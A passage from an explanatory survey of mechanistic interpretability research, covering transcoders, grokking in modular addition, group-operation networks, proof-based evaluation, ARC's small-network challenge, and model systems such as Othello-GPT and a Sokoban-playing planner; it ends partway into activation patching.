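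Olah and colleagues trained pairs of networks, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starting points. The real weights matched within each pair, but the interference weights did not. In a more complicated toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so a researcher couldn't separate them by throwing away the small ones. Deleting each weight and checking whether the loss goes up is a better test, but it takes much more computation. Olah and colleagues describe all of this as very preliminary.

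*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) applied the test to a one-layer transformer trained on text. The researchers rewrote its 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and logits. They got the features from a transcoder, a second network that learns to predict a layer's output from its input with only a few features active at a time.

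The largest direct connection from the token "IN" to the logits raised the score of "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection can only make the predictions worse. Helpful and harmful connections appeared at every size. Deleting the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (a nat is a unit of prediction error), while deleting 85% raised it by 0.1 nats. The model still had more helpful connections than the original transformer had parameters, so removing the interference didn't make it simple.

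This is stronger evidence than the toy model could provide, because the researchers found a specific interference weight in a trained language model and measured the harm it did. But that model is very small, and testing every connection this way in a large one would be impractical.

### When the replacement learns a different mechanism

Researchers who use a transcoder to explain a network are studying a second network, which they hope works like the original. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how the two can differ. The original layer computes the absolute value of each input separately, using two neurons per input. A transcoder trained on random inputs learns the same solution. Olah then replaced about 5% of the training examples with copies of a single example, in which the first three inputs are 1 and the rest are 0. The transcoder learned an extra feature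 that recognises this example and produces all three absolute values at once.

This happens because transcoder training penalises active features, and on the repeated example one feature can replace three. The transcoder's outputs are correct, but the original layer has nothing that detects that example. A small change to the first input changes only the first output of the original layer, but it changes all three outputs of the transcoder because of the extra feature.

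Olah therefore penalized the transcoder for responding differently from the original layer to small changes in the input. This removed the extra feature, though it left some of the others slightly distorted. A transcoder might still avoid the penalty by using features that have large weights but are barely active. Superposition also affects how the original network responds to small changes, so Olah doesn't think a transcoder should match those responses perfectly.

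*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) found a related problem with transcoders whose features can write to several later layers. In a toy model that computes logical functions by a known mechanism, these transcoders could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations and still match the model's behaviour. Neither toy model shows how often these problems occur in large language models, but the repeated-example problem requires only repeated data and a penalty on active features, and internet text contains plenty of repetition.

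## Can a small trained network be understood completely?

In the superposition experiments, researchers chose beforehand which features a network should store. A harder test is to train a small network on a task, let it find its own method, and then try to work out the whole computation from its weights. In the best-known attempt, the network learned to add.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Clocks work the same way with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It reads the two numbers and an equals sign, and outputs a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. Each number is a separate token, so at the start of training "5" is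 no more closely related to "6" than to "90".

The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but still did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers first reported this late jump from memorising to generalising in 2022 and call it "grokking". Memorised answers don't help with unseen pairs, so by the end the network must have had some general way to add.

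### Adding angles

Suppose we place the numbers 0 to 112 evenly around a circle. Adding two numbers modulo 113 is then the same as adding their angles, because going past a full turn has the same effect as subtracting 113. We can also space the numbers so that each is $k$ steps around from the last, which puts the number $a$ at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is called the frequency.

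According to Nanda and colleagues, the network first turns each input into the sine and cosine of its angle, at a few frequencies. The attention heads and MLP then combine them using two identities from school trigonometry. If $\alpha$ is the angle of $a$ and $\beta$ is the angle of $b$, then

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta, \qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

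Since $\alpha+\beta = w_k(a+b)$, this gives the network the sine and cosine of the sum's angle.

Finally, the output weights score each candidate answer $c$ by computing

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

and adding up the results over the frequencies. This step is easy for a network because $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ don't depend on the input, so they can be fixed weights. The score is highest when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113, because the cosine of zero or of any number of full turns is 1.

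The same method works modulo 7. If $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, the sum is 8 and the right answer is 1. The scores are:

| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than the highest-scoring wrong answers. Using two frequencies raises this margin to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at the other.

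Extra frequencies matter more with 113 numbers, because wrong answers can score closer to the right one. The trained network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, since 8 × 14 is one short of 113. But if the five frequencies count equally, that answer scores about 1.4 in total, while the right answer scores 5.

### The evidence for the algorithm

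The first clue was periodic structure throughout the network. Nanda and colleagues broke the network's input vectors down into 56 possible frequencies and found only six of noticeable size. Later parts of the network used five of those.

They then looked at the weights that connect the MLP neurons to the logits. Almost all of these weights' effect came from ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, though the weights could in principle respond to many different patterns of neuron activity. The neurons' activity along these directions closely followed $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, as the algorithm predicts. A weighted sum of the five cosines $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ explained 95% of the variance in the more than 1.4 million logits across all inputs.

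Interventions also supported the account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the network much worse. Removing everything else cut its loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP's output halved the loss. When the researchers removed those directions instead, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

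This is about as much evidence as anyone has for a mechanism in a trained network, but it leaves gaps. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines that approximate their outputs raised the loss by only 3%. But the formulas don't explain how the neurons multiply a sine by a cosine when each neuron can only add up its inputs and set negative totals to zero.

### What happens before the jump

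Because they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it earlier in training, using two measurements. "Restricted loss" is the network's loss when it can use only the five key frequencies, so it falls as the general algorithm improves. "Excluded loss" is the loss on the training pairs without those frequencies, so it measures how well the network can do by memorising.

For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training examples. From then until pass 9,400, restricted loss started to fall and excluded loss rose, while the ordinary training and test losses barely moved. The network was gradually building the general algorithm during this period. Test accuracy jumped over the next few thousand passes, as the network got rid of what it had memorised.

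The likely cause is weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights during training. The general algorithm needs smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it once both give the right answers on the training pairs. Networks took much longer to generalise with less weight decay, and never did so without weight decay or a similar way to discourage memorising.

Later work described grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. Barez and colleagues note that this theory correctly predicted two new effects. In "ungrokking", a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising when it trains on less data. In "semi-grokking", the late jump reaches only partial accuracy. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) reports that researchers soon found grokking in other kinds of network, though some had suspected that it happened only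 in transformers.

However, Nanda and colleagues had to know the finished algorithm before they could define restricted and excluded loss, and even then they couldn't predict when the jump would happen. Someone trying to predict a new ability in a large language model wouldn't yet know the finished mechanism, so they couldn't design a measurement for it.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that similar networks can add in a different way. They called the algorithm above the "clock". They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to give every position the same weight. Both learned to add perfectly and placed the numbers on circles, but the network with fixed attention didn't use the clock algorithm.

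The network instead took the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. The midpoint lies on a line at half the angle of the sum, so the network can recover the answer by doubling that angle. Zhong and colleagues call this the "pizza" algorithm because the midpoints for each answer lie in a pair of opposite slices.

The pizza algorithm also goes some way towards explaining how simple neurons can do trigonometry. To double an angle $t$, a network can use the approximation

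$$\cos(2t) \approx |\cos t| - |\sin t|.$$

A network can compute an absolute value with two neurons, as in the superposition experiments, so it doesn't have to multiply anything. The circuits in the trained networks were more complicated versions of this.

The two algorithms give different scores:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{pizza: } |\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor is the distance from the centre of the circle to the midpoint. For example, 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1 modulo 7. With one frequency, the clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in all three cases, while the pizza gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22. If the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and carries little information about the answer. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one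 circle usually aren't on another. The fixed-attention network got 33% of the answers right with one circle and 91% with three.

Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the algorithms apart. When they isolated one circle in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula explained about 75%. If they had known only about the clock, they might have taken 75% as a decent first explanation rather than a sign that the network was using a different algorithm.

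They also varied the amount of attention gradually between the two designs. Networks switched quite sharply from the pizza to the clock as attention increased, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in these experiments, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for placing the numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues left the other algorithms for future work, so this research didn't explain every solution to modular addition.

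### Two explanations for the same network

Addition modulo 113 is an example of a group, a collection of things that we can combine and undo according to certain rules. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another. Doing one shuffle and then another always has the same effect as some single shuffle, though the order matters. Researchers trained small networks to find that single shuffle, but disagreed about how the networks did it.

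Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a general version of the clock algorithm. Mathematicians can represent each element $a$ of a group as a matrix $\rho(a)$, chosen so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. On this account, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and scores each candidate $c$ by

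$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$ and the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, the clock's score again.

The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely used two sets of matrices. The simpler set records only whether a shuffle amounts to an odd or even number of swaps. The other set consists of 4 × 4 matrices, and its score for $c$ is the number of cards that $c$ puts in the right place, minus one. The right answer therefore scores 4, and an answer with two cards swapped scores 2.

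These two scores explained 85% of the variance in the logits, and using them alone cut the loss by 70%. Removing the part of the MLP's activity that corresponded to the 4 × 4 matrix $\rho(ab)$ raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55. Networks trained on seven different groups all seemed to follow the same general algorithm, but they learned different sets of matrices, even when they differed only in their random starting point.

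*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) copied this set-up and reached a different conclusion. It found that almost every neuron's input took only a few distinct values, and that each value corresponded to a coset, a particular kind of subset of the group. For example, all the shuffles that move card 5 to the top form a coset.

Suppose a neuron helps to decide whether two shuffles together move card 5 to place 1. The first shuffle moves the card to some place $i$. The second moves whatever is in some place $j$ to place 1. The card ends up in place 1 only if $i = j$. The neuron adds a number for each shuffle:

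| Place ($i$ or $j$) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shuffle, by $i$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Second shuffle, by $j$ | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The total is zero exactly when $i = j$. The neuron sets negative totals to zero, so it is inactive in some cases where the places differ, but a second neuron with the signs reversed is active in those cases. If either neuron is active, card 5 is not in place 1. There are 25 combinations of card and place, and knowing which ones are ruled out is enough to identify the combined shuffle without multiplying any matrices.

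Much of the first paper's evidence fits both explanations. If the network adds one point to a candidate's score for every card in the right place, it produces the same scores as the 4 × 4 matrices, apart from a constant. The 25 facts about cards and places also span the same directions as the entries of those matrices, apart from a constant. Finding those directions in the network, or showing that it needs them, therefore doesn't show whether it multiplies matrices or checks where the cards go.

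The values inside individual neurons are more informative. The coset explanation predicts that a neuron's input will take only a few values, while the matrix explanation allows it to vary much more freely. Stander and colleagues saw the pattern predicted by the coset explanation, but only when they looked at the inputs before the neurons set negative values to zero. They also used interventions to test the properties of their proposed circuit.

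*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that both earlier papers missed a lot of structure inside the networks, and proposes a new explanation that combines their explanations. Both earlier papers had also presented their explanations as complete, so the new one needed a stricter test.

### Understanding measured by proof

One such test uses an explanation to prove how well a network performs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers write a program, called a verifier, that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. A good explanation should let the verifier guarantee an accuracy close to the true one with little computation.

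*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examined this question in one-layer, attention-only transformers that find the largest number in a list. Running such a network on every possible list proves its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works, but there are about 17 million lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. At the other extreme, a proof without any computation can guarantee only that the accuracy is at least zero.

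An explanation can shorten the proof. Suppose the attention head focuses on the largest number and copies it to the output. The verifier could then check only a few thousand pairs of numbers, measuring how much more strongly the head attends to the larger number in each pair, and work out how wrong the network's output could be for any list. If the explanation is false, the guarantee will be poor, because the verifier uses the network's real weights.

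The researchers wrote proofs that guaranteed a level of accuracy and relied on different amounts of understanding. Proofs that used more understanding were shorter, and the researchers could grade an explanation by how close the guaranteed accuracy came to the true accuracy. A percentage of explained variance is harder to interpret, as the pizza network showed.

The main obstacle was small errors that add up. An explanation of a trained network is usually approximate, and a proof must allow for all the errors favouring the wrong answer. If a hundred errors can each change a logit by up to 0.01, the proof must allow for a change of 1. If their signs are random, the total will typically be about 0.1. The guarantee can therefore be poor even when the explanation is good. The researchers also couldn't do much to shorten the part of the proof about what the head copies to the output. They learned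 nothing new from the proofs about how the networks work.

The method revealed more about the group networks. With the combined explanation, the researchers obtained good guarantees for a large fraction of the networks they studied. Many of the remaining networks did not work as the explanation claimed. So the proofs supported the explanation and also helped show where it was wrong, which the earlier evidence had done poorly.

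### Networks with a few hundred parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical AI safety research group, thinks the field is far from fully understanding even very small networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a public collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, all trained on simple tasks. The modular addition transformer has over 200,000 parameters, but its task has a tidy mathematical structure that helps researchers a lot. ARC also has a stricter standard for what counts as an explanation.

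According to ARC, an explanation should let someone estimate a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. Unlike a proof, the estimate has no guarantee, so it doesn't have to assume that every error is as harmful as possible. ARC judges an estimate partly by comparing it with random sampling. If a network is right 95% of the time, testing it on 10,000 random inputs usually gives its accuracy to within a few tenths of a percentage point. An explanation should give an estimate at least as accurate with the same amount of computation.

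ARC has spent most of its time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a set of neurons $h$ after each:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t).$$

The smallest network has two neurons and ten parameters. It takes only two numbers as input, so its task is to find the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to an ideal version in which every parameter is 1 or −1. If the input to this version is 3 and then 5, its neuron activations go from (3, 0) to (2, 0). The logits are then 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so it correctly picks the 3. If the input is 5 and then 3, the activations end at (0, 2) and it picks the second position.

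The trained network is almost as good, with an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. ARC divided the possible inputs into regions where the network's output is a linear function, and predicted this error rate with a few calculations. Estimating it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

To decide whether this counts as full understanding, ARC adds up the surprise, in bits, of the facts the explanation relies on. A fact that had a 50% chance of being true counts as one bit. The explanation uses 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the parameters, 4 for comparisons between pairs of numbers, and about 22 for two pairs that are almost exactly equal, or about 40 in total. ARC thinks training plausibly had to select for about that much, in which case the explanation leaves nothing unexplained. An explanation that used far more bits than training had to select for would just be a long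 list of facts about the network.

The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region would take too many steps to count as a good explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to shorten the work. ARC's estimates roughly matched the results of sampling, and ARC believes it "more-or-less" understands this network.

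ARC's main unsolved case is a network with 16 neurons and 432 parameters that takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. One tracks the largest number so far, with a delay of one step. Others help track what the largest number would be without one recent position. This is useful because if leaving out a position lowers the maximum, that position must hold the largest number, and the new maximum is the second-largest.

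ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But the handmade network has 22 neurons, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's 16 neurons to any of the handmade ones. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, and the errors in ARC's approximations grow as it moves on to more complicated neurons. ARC has therefore challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. It would consider it a major breakthrough if someone succeeded on this network or on most of the larger ones in the collection.

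The comparison with sampling also has a practical purpose. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes how the organisation refocused on this goal in 2025. If an AI system would do something catastrophic once in a billion uses, a million test runs would probably miss it. ARC hopes to estimate the probability of such behaviour from the model's structure, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Such an estimate could be useful even if nobody could follow the reasoning behind it, and ARC doubts that "interpretability" is the right word for its approach.

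ARC's *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that beats sampling on wide MLPs whose weights are still random, before any training. Random weights have predictable statistics, which the method can use in place of an explanation of each neuron. Training changes those statistics in ways that depend on the task, so we can't infer from this result how to handle the 432-parameter network.

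## What makes a network a good model system?

ARC's public challenge invites other researchers to work on the same 432-parameter network. Biologists have long concentrated their efforts in a similar way, and much of genomics and neuroscience is based on studies of a few species, such as the bacterium *E. coli*, fruit flies, mice and macaque monkeys.

One benefit of a common model system is that researchers can share tools. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of recording the activity of one type of neuron in a mouse. Researchers label a protein with a fluorescent marker, and earlier work on mice suggests which proteins to try. They can also check a surprising result against other laboratories' findings in the same species. In interpretability, such checks could expose explanations that look convincing only because they are too simple.

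The analogy is weaker for applying findings to other networks. Mice and people share ancestors, but two networks trained separately from random parameters don't. If they learn the same mechanism, it is because their data, design or training led them to it, and sometimes they learn different ones. For example, the networks that combined card shuffles could learn different sets of matrices when only their random starting points differed. The main exception is a chat model made by training an existing language model further, which may inherit mechanisms from the original.

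A network's developers can train it again from a new starting point, called a random seed, and see whether it comes out the same. Biologists don't have this advantage, because they can't rerun the evolution of the fruit fly.

### Choosing a network

According to Sharkey and colleagues, an ideal model system is open source, easy and cheap to use, and representative of many systems and phenomena. Other researchers should be able to repeat its training using public data, and it should have several versions trained with different random seeds. Researchers have not yet agreed on which network to use, and the most popular ones meet only some of these criteria.

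Open training data matters because it helps researchers interpret what they find in a network. For example, researchers could recognise the connection from "IN" to "utions" as interference because they could check the training text. Without that text, they might have looked for the connection's purpose.

The table compares four candidates. Pythia is a family of language models that the non-profit EleutherAI built for research. Gemma 2 2B is a small Google model. Google DeepMind has published sparse autoencoders, which act as feature dictionaries, for every layer of it, so other researchers don't have to train their own. Othello-GPT predicts moves in a board game.

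| Network | Parameters | Public weights | Public training data | Several seeds | Representative of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | Yes | No | Only in copies trained by others | Small language models from 2019 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | Yes | Yes, with its order | Yes, for smaller sizes | Language models without chat training |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion | Yes, under Google's terms | No | No | Small language models from 2024 |
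| Othello-GPT | About 25 million | Yes | Yes | Cheap to train more | Transformers that track a simple, changing world |

Pythia meets these criteria best, but researchers also value earlier work on the same network. GPT-2 Small has years of published results, including a detailed account of the circuit it uses to complete sentences with the right name, and Gemma has published dictionaries of its features. The criteria also conflict, because the networks that take the least compute to study tend to be the least like the ones people use.

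### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, was one of the first model systems in the field. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that researchers should study individual neurons and their connections closely, much as biologists study cells, and hoped to find meaningful algorithms in the weights.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used ten neurons in one layer as a test case for whether single neurons represent anything meaningful, which many researchers doubted. They claimed that each neuron detects curves in a particular orientation, whatever their size or colour, and has no other significant function. They also claimed that together the neurons cover every orientation.

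They began with feature visualisation, which adjusts an image until it makes a neuron as active as possible. The result was always a curve, even when they also optimised for variety among the images. This makes it unlikely that the neurons respond equally strongly to something else. However, a neuron might behave differently on ordinary photographs, which rarely contain such perfect curves.

For one neuron, Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without looking at how strongly each one activated the neuron. He labelled them "curve", "imperfect curve", "opposing curve" or "unrelated". When the neuron was strongly active, the photographs nearly always contained a suitable curve. Many of them also showed clocks, so the neuron could have been a clock detector. But its input is a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer, so the researchers could trace which parts of a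 photograph had activated it, and they found that these were the curves.

The evidence is less clear for weak activations, which are far more common. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the neuron's average activity. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to noisy images and labelling mistakes, and tracing revealed faint curves in many photographs that Cammarata had labelled "unrelated". They may be right, but this is the weakest part of their argument that the neuron has no other function.

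The researchers also drew their own images so that they could change one property at a time. Some simple drawings of curves activated the neuron far more than photographs did, up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Angles had a weaker effect, which grew as the researchers rounded the corner. The drawings also revealed a flaw, since barely visible changes to a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

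These experiments all concern what activates the neurons. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) showed how the network computes those activations. They worked backwards through the weights and found that the network builds curves from lines and edges. Olah then used these ideas to write a program that set the weights of a new network without copying InceptionV1's. The new network reproduced hundreds of neurons across five layers.

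The handmade curve neurons responded to drawn curves much as the originals did, across a range of sizes and orientations. This is a demanding test, because a network built from a vague or incomplete explanation probably wouldn't work at all. But differences in colour and texture disrupted the handmade neurons' responses, while the originals are mostly unaffected by them. The explanation therefore covers the geometry of curve detection but leaves out some of what makes the learned version work on photographs.

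The ten original curve detectors left gaps in the orientations they covered. Three years later, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used a new tool, sparse autoencoders, to find more curve features that filled some of these gaps. Some neurons that had previously made no sense turned out to contribute to interpretable features. The researchers could recognise the new features as missing detectors because earlier work had already mapped the others.

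### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. A player must place each disc so that a straight line of the opponent's discs is trapped between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A single move can flip discs in several directions, and a disc may change colour many times during a game.

Othello-GPT has a similar design to GPT-2. Researchers trained it to predict the next move in a game of Othello from a list of earlier moves, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. It learned to give legal moves reliably. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that it could do so by picking up superficial patterns in the lists or by keeping track of the board.

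In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained probes to read the board from the network's activations. Nonlinear probes, which are themselves small neural networks, predicted the contents of each square with few errors. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes the result as an "accurate-but-imperfect" model of the board.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the network used this information. They changed its activations until the probe decoded a board that differed from the original in exactly one square. This changed which moves were legal, but the list of earlier moves stayed the same. The network's predictions shifted to fit the altered board, so it does use this information.

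It later turned out that the probes could be much simpler. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, asked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), instead of whether it was black or white. Let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc's colour is then

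$$c = m \times t,$$

where 1 means black and −1 means white. If the network represents $m$ as a direction, the same direction means "black" on one turn and "white" on the next, so a linear probe for colour can't use it on every turn. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" works well. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), its accuracy exceeds 99% from the end of the fourth layer onwards.

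This also made the intervention simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg added a multiple of the "mine" vector for that square to the residual stream at every layer. Later work found linear board representations even in transformers with one layer and one attention head, though they were stronger in deeper networks.

Researchers still disagree about how the network computes the board and uses it to choose legal moves. Some think it has learned a model of the game's world, while others think it has learned a large collection of local rules, such as "C4 is legal if D4 is yours and E4 is mine". Every legal move in Othello is covered by 960 such rules, one for each possible combination of starting square, direction and number of trapped discs. A network with thousands of neurons could plausibly store many of them separately.

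The two views are more compatible than they sound. Local rules of this kind take the board state as input, so a network that uses them must still represent the board. In the usual account, Othello-GPT first updates the board and then works out the legal moves, and local rules could do both. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* looks for such rules by fitting decision trees, which are flowcharts of simple questions, to the activity of individual neurons.

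The disagreement is about whether the network has a general procedure for finding trapped lines or a collection of separate rules. A general procedure should work anywhere on the board, whereas separate rules could fail on patterns that were rare in training. The probes and the one-square interventions can't settle this, because the network would be expected to represent the board and use that representation in either case. Comparing the network's mistakes on rare and common patterns would be more informative.

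### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player moves around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. Solving a level usually requires looking many moves ahead.

Researchers have studied a recurrent network called DRC that plays the game well. It learned by trial and error, without an explicit model that predicts what each move will do. For every move, it runs the same three layers three times. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of activations that roughly lines up with the board. The network solves more levels when it gets extra time to compute before its first move, which suggests it plans.

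*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for the plan with small linear probes. One type of probe used only a square's 32 activations in one layer to predict whether the network would later push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so they weren't simply computing the plan themselves.

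When the researchers made the network wait for five moves at the start of a level, the predictions improved as it kept computing. The network seemed to extend its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

To test whether the network followed these plans, Bush and colleagues designed 200 levels in which it could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The network normally takes the short route. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, this made the network walk the long route and solve the level in 90% to 99% of cases. In the box levels, the success rate was 56% to 81%.

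Random vectors of similar size also worked about 30% of the time in most cases, though results varied a lot between vectors. Some of the effect may therefore come from disrupting the network's tendency to take the short route. But the probe vectors did better on average in every comparison, which is good evidence that the network uses the plans they describe.

The probes didn't explain how the network makes its plans. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) had released a trained DRC network and proposed it as a model organism for learned planning. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined that network's weights and found that researchers could read much of the plan without probes. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high activation on a square means the network plans to push a box right from there.

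Of the network's 96 channels, 59 carry parts of the plan. When the researchers erased what these channels had stored from the previous move, the share of levels solved fell by 58%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by only 10%. Erasing a random 37 of the planning channels reduced it by 41%, so the difference isn't fully explained by the number of channels erased.

The weights between these channels show how the plan grows. If a "right" channel is active on one square, the weights activate it on the next square to the right. Other weights extend the plan backwards from the target or around a corner. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along the path and erase it, so that another route can replace it. If the plan contains two routes for the same box, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger route remains.

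Since plans grow by about a square at a time, this explanation predicts that the network will choose whichever route connects first, even if it isn't the shortest. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues planted two unfinished routes in the network's activations, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network chose the longer route when each needed two more squares to reach the target, but chose the shorter one when the longer route needed three.

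They also guessed that the network failed on boards much larger than the 10 × 10 ones it had trained on because its plans faded before reaching the target. Increasing the weights that maintain its plans by 20% let it solve a zigzag puzzle on boards up to 25 × 25, compared with 15 × 15 before. Few explanations of trained networks have been useful enough to fix a failure like this.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a "mesa-optimizer", meaning a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. The evidence for planning is strong, but the claim about goals depends more on interpretation. For instance, training penalised every move, yet the activations don't seem to measure a plan's length. The network usually prefers short routes only because they connect sooner. The researchers also can't explain when it switches between boxes, or why moving an obstacle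 slightly can change its plan.

### Learning the quirks of one network

The main risk of relying on a model system is that researchers will mistake its peculiarities for general facts about neural networks. Retraining with new random seeds helps rule out accidents of a single training run. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar planning channels and similar weights for extending plans in four more DRC networks, though all five networks had the same design and played the same game.

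That design may explain much of what they found. Each activation in a channel belongs to one square, and information usually moves only one square at a time, so it is natural for the network to store its plan as arrows on a map and extend it square by square. A transformer, which can move information between distant positions in one step, might plan completely differently. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different kind of image-processing network, but that doesn't show it used the same algorithm.

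There is stronger evidence that curve detectors are general, because Cammarata and colleagues found them in every vision model they examined in detail. But curves are a basic part of images, so detecting them is useful in many networks. Assuming that different networks share a mechanism for a rare or complicated task would be much riskier.

A convenient network can also influence which methods researchers develop. Individual channels were easy to read in the Sokoban network, but a method that relies on this could fail on language models, whose neurons are harder to interpret. Sharkey and colleagues warn that researchers may learn only facts about their chosen networks that have no immediate practical use, and recommend pursuing practical goals at the same time.

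Every new result on a network gives the next researcher another reason to choose it, even if it has become less like the systems people care about. GPT-2 Small wasn't trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests, so we could understand it perfectly and still not know how a modern chat model refuses them.

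## How do researchers test whether one part of a network causes a behaviour?

Before researchers edited Othello-GPT's representation of the board, they had found directions in its activations that encoded the contents of each square. Researchers studying a language model often don't have such directions to work with. They usually start with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the network into another to see how the output changes.

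### Activation patching

Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find out which parts carry information about the landmark, we can use the three runs that Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*:

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt, called the clean prompt, and store its activations.
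2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, called the corrupted prompt, and record the output.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one part's activation with the stored one and let the rest of the network compute as usual.

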